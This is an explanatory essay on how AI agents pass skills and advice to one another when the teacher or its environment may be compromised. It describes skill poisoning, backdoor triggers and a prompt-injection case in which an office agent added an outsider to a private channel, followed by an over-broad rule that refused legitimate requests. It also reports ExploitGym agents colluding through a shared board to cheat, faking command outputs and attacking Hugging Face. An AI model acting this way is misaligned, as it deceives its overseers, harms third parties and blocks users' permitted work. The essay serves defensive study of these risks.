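# How AI agents can teach one another when the teacher or the environment may be compromised

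## What it means for one AI agent to teach another

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, repeatedly observing its surroundings, acting and observing the result. Agents can improve with practice, but practice takes time and computing power, so researchers have looked since at least the early 2010s for ways to let one agent pass on what it has learned to another. Since late 2025 a common file format has made it easy to hand written know-how from one company's agent to another's, but whoever receives it has to decide how far to rely on it.

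Suppose a wholesaler's agent, A, has spent some months cleaning the company's spreadsheets. A has learned that some branches write the day before the month and others write the month first, that amounts sometimes arrive as text and are left out of the totals, and that two rows with the same order number are nearly always one order entered twice. Another firm has just set up an agent, B, to do the same job on its own files, and wants to use what A has learned. A's firm is willing to share, but the two firms barely know each other, and B cannot inspect A's files, its instructions or the software it runs on.

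Here, A is the teacher and B is the learner. A lesson is anything A passes on to change how B acts, from a single tip to a million lines of training data.

### Two kinds of agent

A and B are language-model agents, each made up of a language model, which continues text, and ordinary software around it. The model reads its context (the goal, its standing instructions and what has happened so far) and writes the next action, such as a command to open a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model writes again. The model's parameters, the numbers its developers set in training, normally stay fixed while it works. A therefore keeps what it learned from months of practice only if its software stores it outside the model or somebody trains the model again.

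*Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard description of a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ (a number that measures how well it did) and arrives in a new state. It learns by continually adjusting its policy $\pi$, which gives each available action a probability, to collect more reward in the long run. Many agents keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

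Both kinds of agent produce trajectories. A trajectory records the observations, actions and outcome of one attempt at a task.

### Four ways a lesson travels

The smallest lesson is advice on a single action. B finds two rows with the same order number and asks A what to do, and A tells it to delete the second. This needs very little common ground. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), teacher and student must share a set of actions and a way to communicate, and the student treats the advised action as a promising one to try. B usually isn't given a reason for the advice, so it has to trust both A's competence and A's good will. The advice also applies narrowly. Ye and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that sees the eight cells around it. Under the usual methods, a second robot can advise it only after visiting a place where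 all eight cells look the same. Their own method also lets advice carry over when one cell differs. A reinforcement-learning agent can recover from bad advice fairly easily because it keeps collecting its own rewards, which can later outweigh the advice if they are genuine. However, B can't restore the row it deleted unless it kept a copy.

A could instead give B its trajectories, which record every command and result. B can then work out for itself why a step succeeded, but it cannot tell whether the events took place as recorded, whether A's firm left out the failures, or whether the outcome at the end of each record is right. B can easily delete a bad trajectory, but the conclusions it drew from that trajectory are harder to find. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google Research that shows this difficulty, although nobody was attacking it.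 The system keeps raw trajectories, notes about them and finished skills in three separate layers. When a new skill does badly in testing, the software restores the old skill but keeps the notes, because they help with the next attempt. A wrong note would also stay until a later edit happened to correct it.

Most lessons shared today are of the third kind, the skill. A skill is a stored, reusable set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A person can write one, or a language model can produce one from trajectories, which is called skill extraction. B gets a page or two on how to clean a spreadsheet, perhaps with a script. The page is short enough to read, which is its main advantage over a pile of logs, but it doesn't include the evidence behind the lesson. B must trust that the rule about order numbers came from real cases and that those cases resemble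 its own. B's firm can remove the lesson by deleting the file, but that doesn't undo the changes B has already made to spreadsheets or anything the script did while it ran.

The last way is distillation, in which B's firm trains B's model on A's outputs. The lesson is then stored in the model's parameters, not in text that B reads while it works. A person can review the training data beforehand, but has to trust that its visible content accounts for everything the model will learn from it. No one can delete a single sentence of the lesson afterwards. The firm has to go back to a copy of the model from before the training, or train it again and hope that this removes what it learned.

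### From advice to skill files

Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor motivated early work in the field with an example in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*: a robot already working in a factory should be able to instruct a new one, even if the new robot comes from another manufacturer and represents its knowledge differently. In *Teaching on a Budget*, they let a teacher suggest actions to a student a limited number of times in the video game Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to get up a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017), which also used Pac-Man, found that both a teacher's average score and how much the score varied relative to that average mattered in judging a teacher. By 2020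 the field was large enough for Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) to propose two frameworks for organising it in *Agents Teaching Agents*. Nearly all of this work assumed that the agents were cooperative. In their review of the field, Ye and colleagues name one exception, an earlier paper of their own in which some agents deliberately gave false advice.

Language models let agents store what they learned as code or text. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved what it had worked out as code. ExpeL wrote down its experience of household tasks, websites and question answering as text, and Agent Workflow Memory did the same for websites. In all three systems, the teacher and the learner were the same agent at different times.

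The step to sharing between strangers came on 16 October 2025, when Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format for skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the format as an open standard that December, and other agents such as Goose now read it. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which must open with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. Below these, the author writes whatever instructions seem useful. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

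An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a description seems to match the task, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md, then opens the other files if it needs them. This keeps the context short, but it also means that the description A wrote determines when B will use A's skill. B can also run a script from the folder without reading it, which Anthropic reasonably presents as a way to save context.

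Agent Skills' *Specification* has no field for evidence that a skill works, such as the tasks on which somebody tried it and the results. Author and version appear only as examples of optional metadata, where anyone can type anything. The official checking tool checks that the opening lines are valid and follow the naming rules. The programmer Simon Willison enjoyed how short the specification was but called it "quite heavily under-specified". Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly. A cryptographic signature would at least show who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but in March 2026 the software company Red Hat knew of no widely known initiative to sign skills.

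### How much a reused skill helps

The reason to want any of this is that an agent with good skills should solve more tasks. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, tested this with eleven models and 809 tasks: 417 that involve several simulated apps, 300 pieces of office work and 92 data-science problems. Each agent worked through its tasks in order. It wrote skills as it went, and the software gave it up to five stored skills whose descriptions best matched what it was about to do. One group of agents wrote one skill per task. The other group split each task into subtasks and wrote one skill for each of those. Both groups ran with skills as text, with skills as Python functions and with no skills at all. Average success, in percent:

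| | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per whole task | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| One skill per subtask | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills made the agents worse, while subtask skills made them slightly better. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but when Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a new order, all four effects kept their direction and roughly their size. With two of the models, they also gave subtask skills to the agents that normally wrote whole-task ones. Those agents did 9.9 points better than with their own skills, so the skills themselves account for much of the difference.

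The worst case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the app tasks. It solved 27.3% of them without skills and 1.0% with whole-task code skills. In 69% of the tasks it stopped within two steps, because it called the stored function once and treated the task as finished. B could do the same with a function that A wrote for the wholesaler's March accounts.

Feng and colleagues also looked for a way to tell good skills from bad ones in advance. Let $c_j$ be the similarity in meaning between a skill and task $j$, as a standard text-comparison model measures it. They call a skill specific if its best match among the tasks is closer than two random tasks are to each other, and abstract if its relevance spreads over many of the $N$ tasks:

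$$\text{utility}(s) = \Pr\big[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i,t_k)\big] \cdot \frac{\exp H(\text{softmax}(c/0.1))}{N}$$

The first factor is specificity, where $t_i$ and $t_k$ are the two random tasks. The second is abstractness, where the entropy $H$ is high when the similarities are nearly even. When Feng and colleagues split each skill library into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half, the high-scoring half outperformed the other in all six comparisons, though by less than 1.5 points in three of them. B could compute this score for A's skill before using it. But the score measures how well a skill fits the tasks, and a skill written to do harm can also fit them well. Feng and colleagues leave for future work the question of which stored skills to trust.

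Each agent in that study reused its own skills, which should be the easy case because the same model does the same kind of work, with nobody who might want to mislead it. Tang and colleagues passed skills between different models, and one of their tests consists of spreadsheet tasks. The table shows the percentage of those tasks each learner solved, by the model that developed the skill.

| Learner | No skill | Skill from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
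|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

Qwen-3.5-9B did twice as well with the larger Qwen model's skill as with none, and much better than the 33.6% it reached with a skill of its own. But with the skill from the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, Gemini-3.5-Flash had nearly two thirds fewer successes. That skill contained workarounds, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, that helped the small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. It also prescribed so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of permitted steps. Weak models can still be useful teachers, since the same small model's skill raised Gemini's score on mathematics problems from 33.0%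 to 67.5%.

Skills also transferred between models in other experiments from 2026, but the gains varied. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports gains of about 35 to 44 points when six other models used skills from Claude Opus 4.6. *SkillRevise* (2026) found more uneven gains on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. Skills from GPT-5.5 raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 16 successes to 33, but Kimi-2.6 only from 16 to 19. Both models did better still with skills revised for them. Transfer also depends on the job. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for handling PDF files developed in one professional role lowered results in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

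### What the learner needs of its own

Tang and colleagues tested each new version of a skill on tasks with known answers, and their software kept it only if it beat the best score so far. The small model's spreadsheet skill passed this test and helped the small model itself. Nobody had lied to Gemini, but the test had measured only how well the skill worked for the small model. So even a truthful report from A that its skill works tells B only that the skill works for A, and B has no guarantee that the report is truthful.

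B needs to check the lesson against a trust anchor, which is something the learner can rely on that does not come from the teacher. This might be twenty spreadsheets that a bookkeeper at B's firm has cleaned by hand. B can run A's skill on copies of the originals and compare the results with the bookkeeper's. If B's firm ships some orders in two parts, so that two rows rightly share an order number, the comparison will probably show that A's rule about duplicates is wrong for B's firm. But the comparison will miss a fault that appears only in a kind of file the twenty do not include, or a script that cleans every sheet correctly and also sends it to a stranger.

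A larger anchor would catch more but cost more to build, and a firm that could check every lesson completely would have little need of a teacher. Without an anchor, B cannot tell whether A is good or bad. This leaves open what B must have of its own before it can safely learn from A.

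## What makes a lesson unsafe

Suppose B adopts A's rule about duplicate orders and finds a week later that the rule has deleted forty genuine rows. B's firm would learn more by asking where the fault was introduced and what exactly is wrong with the rule than by asking whether A lied. The answers to those two questions are largely independent, because the same bad rule can result from A lying, someone tampering with it on the way, or B introducing the fault itself.

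### Where the corruption enters

A lesson is most obviously unsafe when the teacher is malicious, meaning that A, or whoever controls A, writes it to harm the firm that uses it. Skills suit this purpose well because they consist of instructions, so a malicious instruction stands out less in a skill than in a web page written to inform readers. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RouteGuard*, call a skill an "instruction-like carrier" and argue that this makes screening for suspicious wording unreliable. For example, a line about saving a copy to a shared folder might be the attack or the purpose of the skill.

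A can also be honest but have learned in a compromised environment, where an adversary controls some of what A observes or the feedback it gets. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies agents that improve their skills by practising on a set of tasks. The attacker can add a limited number of tasks to the set, writing both the instruction and the reference answer for each, but has no access to the agent's model, skills or trajectories. The paper calls this setup realistic because practice tasks may come from public sources or from users. If A practised on a public collection of spreadsheets, an attacker could have contributed files whose "correct" versions leave out one supplier's invoices. A would get full marks for leaving them out and would pass the rule on in good faith. The added tasks don't always work, though. In one of the paper's tests, an attack called TextGrad-Poison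 never succeeded against Trace2Skill, a skill-extraction system, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model.

An attacker can also alter the lesson between A and B. A crude attack changes a line of the skill on the server that hosts it. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler attack. The attacker cannot change a recorded action, output or test result, but can choose which successful trajectories go into skill extraction, up to a limit, and can attach notes to them. The attacker therefore decides what the learner will see, even though every trajectory is genuine.

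Finally, B can misinterpret a sound lesson. Suppose A sends trajectories in which it deleted rows that shared an order number, a date and an amount. B's model summarizes them as "delete rows with repeated order numbers", leaving out the date and amount. B then stores a different rule from the one A followed, even though A was honest and the records arrived complete.

Even if B's firm could prove that A is honest, that would rule out only the malicious teacher. A could mean well and report exactly what it experienced, and the lesson could still be unsafe because of the planted practice files, the selected trajectories or B's careless summary. A signature on the skill would not reveal the planted files either, because A's firm would have signed the lesson in good faith.

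### What can be wrong with the lesson

The next table leaves aside how the fault got in. The examples are lessons that A might send to B.

| Kind of lesson | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | It does not work as claimed. | "Amounts stored as text are always in euros", when some are in dollars. |
| With a harmful side effect | It does what it claims, and also something the learner's user would not accept. | A script cleans the sheet and overwrites the only original. |
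| Backdoored | It does harm only when a chosen trigger is present. | A script works correctly until one customer's name appears, and then changes that customer's balance. |
| Over-broad | It is right where the teacher learned it, and the learner applies it where it is wrong. | "Delete the second of two rows with the same order number", at a firm that ships orders in two parts. |
| Accurate, but not to be passed on | It works as claimed, and using it harms the user or somebody else. | "The monthly check looks only at the final total, so you can type in the expected figure." |

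One lesson can belong in several rows. "Poisoned" has no row because it describes how a lesson came about. A lesson is poisoned if somebody shaped it so that the learner would act against its own or its user's interests. The euro rule is poisoned if A's firm made it up to damage a competitor, and merely false if A had never seen a dollar invoice, but B loses the same amount of money either way. A backdoor is the exception because it is always deliberate, since somebody has to choose the trigger.

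B could notice a side effect sooner than a backdoor. The overwritten original is missing after the first run, if anyone looks for it, but the customer's balance stays correct through any number of test runs that don't include that customer. Because a backdoor needs its trigger, the attacker in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* acts twice, first planting the practice tasks and later attaching the trigger to a task the agent is about to do.

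### Over-breadth, exactly

Zhang and colleagues give over-breadth a precise form. Take a behaviour $p$, such as deleting the second of two rows with the same order number. Let $\Gamma^*$ be the set of contexts in which $p$ is valid. Let $s$ be a skill, $\mathrm{Beh}(s)$ the behaviours that it contains, and $\hat\Gamma_s(p)$ the contexts in which $s$ causes the agent to apply $p$. The skill is over-broad with respect to $p$ if

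$$p \in \mathrm{Beh}(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\Gamma_s(p) \setminus \Gamma^* \neq \varnothing .$$

In words, a skill is over-broad if it contains the behaviour and the agent applies that behaviour in at least one context where it is not valid. For A's rule, $\Gamma^*$ contains the files in which an order number repeats only by mistake. If the skill makes B apply the rule to every file, $\hat\Gamma_s(p)$ also contains the files with split shipments, so the skill is over-broad.

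One bad context is enough to make a lesson over-broad, so most useful rules of thumb meet this definition. The definition doesn't measure how often B will meet a bad context or how much damage would result.

Over-breadth depends on the learner as well as the text, because $\hat\Gamma_s(p)$ covers what the skill causes an agent to do. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) reports cases in which a rule contained the right exception but the agent still refused a legitimate request because it resembled an attack. B could therefore receive a skill with the right limits and apply it too widely, while another agent with the same file might not.

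The reverse fault is failing to apply a skill in a context where it is valid. Usually B only loses part of the benefit. But if the lesson is a rule for spotting attacks, B may miss an attack in that context.

### Cases that strain the definitions

**A true rule with its exception left out.** Suppose A's firm splits a few shipments too, and A has learned to leave those rows alone. Somebody sends B fifteen genuine, correct trajectories, none of which includes a split shipment. The resulting lesson is true as a report ("deleting the second row was right in these fifteen files") and becomes false only when somebody adds "always". B's skill extraction is likely to add that word or drop the conditions, which has the same effect. B's lesson is then over-broad, whether somebody left the exception out on purpose or the files came from a month without split shipments. *OEP* (2026) calls the raw material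 of such lessons "locally correct but non-transferable experiences". Noor and Jiang describe the OEP attack as the closest in concept to their own, and say it can make an agent draw rules that are too cautious and too general.

**A lesson can go out of date.** A learned that one branch writes the day before the month, and taught this to B. The branch has since installed software that puts the month first, so B reads 03/04 as 3 April when the branch means 4 March. No error message appears, because both are real dates. *Experience Rot* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that used online services. Success with a tool made the agents stop checking their results. When the service later changed without notice, they failed at tasks that had worked before but reported success. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with experience did worse than agents with none. The services were small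 and synthetic, each pair of versions differed in one detail, and the agents ran in a very simple loop. The paper notes that agents with their own verification steps may behave differently. Still, the finding gives some reason not to trust a teacher just because it has long experience.

The definition covers this case if a context includes the date or the software version. The old rule was valid before the update, but B applies it afterwards, so the lesson has become over-broad even though nobody changed it. Checking a lesson only when it is accepted is therefore not enough. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents for physical work, notes that ASPIRE, a robot system with a growing library of stored code, verifies each entry only when adding it. The review also cites a test of how well agents update old skills after new software releases. The test covers 1,158 skills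 in 57 software projects, and the best of six agents scored 69.7% on macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

The conditions a lesson relies on can change over time, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that an adversary can also manipulate them without altering the skill itself. For example, someone who knows that B deletes repeated order numbers could arrange for a genuine order to carry an old number so that B deletes it. This attack happens after B has accepted a sound lesson, so inspecting A, the route or B's own summary would not have revealed it.

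**A real attack can lead to an overly broad security rule.** Noor and Jiang studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), software that watches an agent, judges whether each episode was harmful and writes a security rule from each harmful one. They gave an office agent material containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the episode harmful. SED should have written a rule against membership changes that come from untrusted content, but it often wrote one against all membership changes. After one such episode, the original attack failed in all 60 attempts, but the agent also refused at least one legitimate request in each of ten runs.

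That lesson is unsafe, although a safety measure that counts only blocked attacks would miss the harm. The firm's agent won't add the firm's own new employees to a channel, and the attacker caused this without getting past the defence. The rule is over-broad on the definition above, because refusing is valid when the request comes from untrusted content, but the agent also refuses when it comes from the user. The case has two points of entry, and the bad rule needed both. The attacker supplied the episode, and SED's own rule-writing step widened its meaning. Three other models that Noor and Jiang screened (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) did not follow the hidden instruction, so with them SED would have had nothing to learn from.

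### An accurate lesson that should not travel

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another through an internal service they all used.

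The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

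Within an hour of the first message, one agent posted that the flags could probably be worked out without breaking into anything. A second agent later obtained its real flag and confirmed to the board that it matched the one the shortcut produced. The lesson was true and general, an independent agent had checked it, and it came from agents that had the same kind of task and no apparent wish to mislead the others. But its only use on the board was to cheat, because the agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness. A way into Hugging Face's systems spread similarly. One agent found it, another reproduced it and posted the reproduction, and hundreds joined in. In both cases, replication made the lesson more dangerous, although it would normally be a reason to trust it.

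Whether an agent should pass on a lesson like this shortcut depends on who receives it and what they will do with it. If an agent had reported the shortcut to ExploitGym's developers, for example, they could have repaired the benchmark. B cannot find out who will receive a lesson or how they will use it by testing whether the lesson works.

Zhang and colleagues use "valid" for behaviour that meets the requirements of its task, and it seems better to treat permission separately. If only permitted uses counted as valid, the shortcut would formally meet the definition of over-breadth, because the set $\Gamma^*$ would be empty for an agent under evaluation and every use would fall outside it. In practice, though, adding the missing condition fixes an over-broad rule, while no added condition would make the shortcut acceptable for the agents on the board.

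The board also contained a false lesson. The agents concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the shortcut. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and an agent could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flag. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found the shortcut within four hours and then worked for days on making the cheating look legitimate. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Much of the damage therefore came from the agents' false belief in this check, and it did not require anyone on the board to lie.

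Some of their records were also false. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the output recorded for a command came from something else the agent had arranged to run. All the instances METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were looking for a way to fool the scorer, and no learner was involved. But anyone who later extracted skills from these transcripts would mistake the altered outputs for real ones.

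METR's account is limited because its three investigators spent six days on site, could examine only the period OpenAI set, and left most of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. These limits cast more doubt on the detailed claims about the goals of the agents under investigation than on the number of messages or the fact that the shortcut worked.

### Whether truth is enough

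These cases support a general argument that a learner can be unsafe even if everything it hears is true. For lessons drawn from experience, the argument is as follows.

1. A teacher's evidence consists of what happened in the contexts it met.
2. A learner wants a rule for contexts that the teacher did not meet. Otherwise it would have no use for the lesson.
3. The same true evidence fits several rules, which agree on the teacher's contexts and differ elsewhere.
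4. In some of the other contexts, following the wrong one of these rules does harm.
5. So a learner can have nothing but true evidence and still come away with a harmful rule.

The first two premises do little more than describe the purpose of teaching. The third is the problem of induction. For example, A's fifteen files fit "delete repeated order numbers" and "delete repeated order numbers unless the shipment was split" equally well. Whether the fourth holds depends on the job, since a rule about fonts may be wrong in many contexts without harming anyone.

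*SkillPoison* provides the most direct experimental support. Zhang and colleagues made agents misapply a behaviour without changing any execution or test result. However, their attacker also attached notes explaining why the behaviour had led to success, so the experiment doesn't quite show that true records alone are enough to cause this. When they left the notes out, accuracy on one of three test sets rose from 24% to 96%, about where it was without an attack. The notes may have been true of each case, but they steered the extraction step in a way the records alone did not.

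A lesson that is wrong for B's files could fairly be called untrue, but B can't establish whether it is true by checking A's records, because that also depends on B's own files. Even a lesson that is true for every agent that receives it can be unsafe, as the ExploitGym shortcut was.

A more serious objection is that the argument is correct but has nothing to do with security, because every learner overgeneralises. Gemini lost most of its successes when using the small Qwen model's spreadsheet skill, although no attacker was involved, and the failure in *Experience Rot* required only a change in a service. Noor and Jiang even found their failure without the attack. SED's judge sometimes marked harmless episodes as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same firm or summarising a restricted channel for somebody entitled to read it, and such an episode can lead to an unnecessary restriction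 just as the attack does. They did not measure how often this happens. On this view, an overly broad lesson is an ordinary error, and B should treat it like any other, with more varied examples and more tests.

The objection is right about what is wrong with the lesson. An over-broad rule has the same defect whoever caused it, and the definition by contexts mentions no attacker. It goes wrong on how much testing is enough. For ordinary error, what matters is how often B will run into a bad context in its normal work. If $D$ is the mix of files that B normally gets, that is

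$$\varepsilon = \Pr_{c \sim D}\big[c \in \hat\Gamma_s(p) \setminus \Gamma^*\big].$$

B can estimate $\varepsilon$ by sampling. If A's rule failed on 14% of B's files, a random sample of twenty would contain no failures only about one time in twenty. So twenty files without a failure are decent evidence that the rate is below 14%, and for many jobs a low failure rate is good enough.

An adversary who can influence what B receives can send it a bad context instead of waiting for $D$ to produce one. B may therefore have a measured failure rate near zero and still fail whenever the adversary wants, as long as $\hat\Gamma_s(p) \setminus \Gamma^*$ contains any context the adversary can bring about. This is why Zhang and colleagues' condition is the right one for an attack, although it looks far too strict as a measure of quality. If B works only on files that its firm's own staff produce, and nobody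 hostile can get at those files or the lesson, the firm can reasonably treat over-breadth as ordinary error. It can no longer do so once B starts opening invoices from strangers.

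## Judging a teacher by the results of its advice

B could start by following one tip from A on a copy of a file and checking the result. B observes the result directly, so it can serve as a trust anchor as long as A cannot influence it. Researchers have studied this approach longest in reinforcement-learning agents, which can use their rewards to score advice almost immediately.

### Action advising

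Action advising is a loop:

1. The learner reaches a state $s$.
2. It asks a teacher what to do, or the teacher offers a suggestion unasked.
3. The teacher recommends an action, usually the one with the highest value in its own table $Q(s,a)$.
4. The learner takes that action or one of its own choosing.
5. It sees the reward and learns from it as usual.

A learner can go through this loop thousands of times and improve at the task without learning anything about the teacher. Fachantidis and colleagues, for example, assumed a learner that always follows the advice it gets. To judge a teacher, the learner has to remember whose advice it followed and credit or blame that teacher for the outcome.

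Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, built a method around this extra step. A group of agents learns one task from scratch, each in its own copy of the environment. At every step an agent describes its state to all the others, collects one recommended action from each, adds its own, and picks one at random with unequal chances. It follows peer $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau}}$$

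Here $v_j$ is the agent's trust in peer $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours the peers it trusts. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly among peers, and at a low one it nearly always follows the most trusted. The temperature falls during training, so the agent tries less trusted peers more often early on. This is useful because the agent can only find out how good a peer's advice is by following it.

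After acting, the agent updates its trust in the peer it followed:

$$v_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v_j + \alpha\,\omega, \qquad \omega = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The score $\omega$ is the reward $r$ the agent has just received plus its own estimate, discounted by $\gamma$, of the reward still to come from the new state $s'$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest tip counts relative to all earlier tips. Derstroff and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.99.

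They call this running average "trust values" and compare it with two other ways of setting $v_j$. In the "critic" method, the agent looks up the recommended action in its own value estimates and ignores who sent it. An agent with poor estimates may therefore reject an expert's advice, and it treats a peer that has lied repeatedly the same as any other. In the "agent values" method, the whole group shares one running average for each peer, so one agent's bad experience with a peer quickly lowers the group's trust in it. But this relies on every member to report its results honestly, which a malicious member has no reason to do. In another variant, the agent subtracts from $\omega$ the value it expected from its own choice of action, so a peer gains trust only by improving on what the agent would have done anyway.

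The test with an adversary took place in a square grid. An agent starts in the middle and gets a reward only when it reaches a goal somewhere on the border. One member of the group always advises the others to move away from the goal. A step in the wrong direction earns the same immediate reward as a step in the right one, so the agent can detect the sabotage only through its own estimate of future reward. An agent that has never reached the goal has no useful estimate.

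Agents that weighted all three scores equally learned to ignore the adversary and still learned faster than an agent on its own. Derstroff and colleagues show this as learning curves, without averages. The adversary gave bad advice every time, which makes it about the easiest kind to identify.

In groups without an adversary, the trust scores made little difference. The table gives average reward over all of training. In the first four tasks, a simulated body has to learn to move. "Random choice" means an agent picks among the suggestions without regard to trust.

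| Task | Trust scores | Random choice | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9014 | 9129 | 9270 |
| Walker2d | 2160 | 1970 | 1558 |
| Ant | 2459 | 2109 | 2694 |
| Hopper | 2123 | 2483 | 2059 |
| Grid, 21 × 21 | 72 | 68 | 46 |
| Grid, 27 × 27 | 58 | 69 | 32 |

Derstroff and colleagues write that their method beat the baselines in three of the four movement tasks, but on these averages the lone agent is ahead in two of them. Choosing at random also did about as well overall as choosing by trust, so much of the gain seems to come from having peers to ask. The experiment with the adversary is therefore the main evidence for keeping trust scores.

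An older defence, from the earlier work in which Ye and colleagues introduced deliberately false advice, uses a very similar selection rule. It relies on differential privacy, a set of methods for answering questions about a dataset so that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any answer. According to *More Than Privacy* (2020), the learner collects advice from its neighbours and chooses an adviser with the "exponential mechanism". In its standard form, this picks an option with score $u$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\varepsilon u / 2\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change a score and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. An adviser that always lies gets low scores, so the learner will probably not choose it.

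But a small $\varepsilon$, which gives strong privacy by limiting the influence of any one record, also makes the choice of adviser more random, so the learner is less able to filter out bad advisers. If two advisers' scores differ by $\Delta$, the learner would pick the worse one 38% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.7% at $\varepsilon = 10$.

### A saboteur that waits

Suppose a saboteur gives good advice until the learner's trust in it is 1, then gives one harmful tip that scores −9, then a good tip that scores 1. The update rule gives:

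| | Before | After the harmful tip | After the next good tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.99$ | 1 | −8.90 | 0.90 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

With $\alpha = 0.99$, trust depends almost entirely on the last tip, so one good tip is enough to offset nearly all the harm the saboteur has done to its own rating. But the learner must first follow the saboteur again. If the learner has one other adviser, with trust 1, and a temperature of 1, it will pick the saboteur about once in 20,000 choices. At a temperature of 10, as might happen early in training, it will do so 27% of the time.

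With $\alpha = 0.1$ the learner remembers for longer but reacts slowly. Right after the damage, at a temperature of 1, it still picks the saboteur 27% of the time, so the saboteur can soon do damage again. A patient saboteur can also supply the 22 good tips needed to bring the learner's trust back to 0.9.

B could combine the two settings, using 0.99 when a score is below current trust and 0.1 when it is above. Trust would then fall to −8.9 and recover only to −7.9. But B would also shut out an honest teacher for just as long after one unlucky result. In their experiments, Derstroff and colleagues scaled each score to between −1 and 1 before mixing them, so a single tip could not move trust this far.

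No value of $\alpha$ prevents the first harmful tip, because until then the saboteur's record is identical to an honest adviser's. The saboteur can wait for the step at which the tip will do the most harm. The rule responds only to harm that lowers the reward, so a tip that cleans B's spreadsheet but also sends a copy to a stranger can still raise B's trust.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

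*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes a method with a proven limit on how much harm bad advisers can do, even if they time their lies as cleverly as possible. A learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a row is a duplicate, using $N$ advisers that each start with a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the advisers that say "yes" and of those that say "no", and goes with the larger total. Then it learns the correct answer. If it was wrong, it multiplies the weight of every adviser that was also wrong by a fixed factor below 1, such as one half.

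Suppose the learner makes $M$ mistakes and the best adviser makes $m$. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. After $M$ mistakes the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. The best adviser's weight is still at least $(1/2)^m$, and it cannot exceed the total, so

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \le \frac{m+\log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m+\log_2 N)$$

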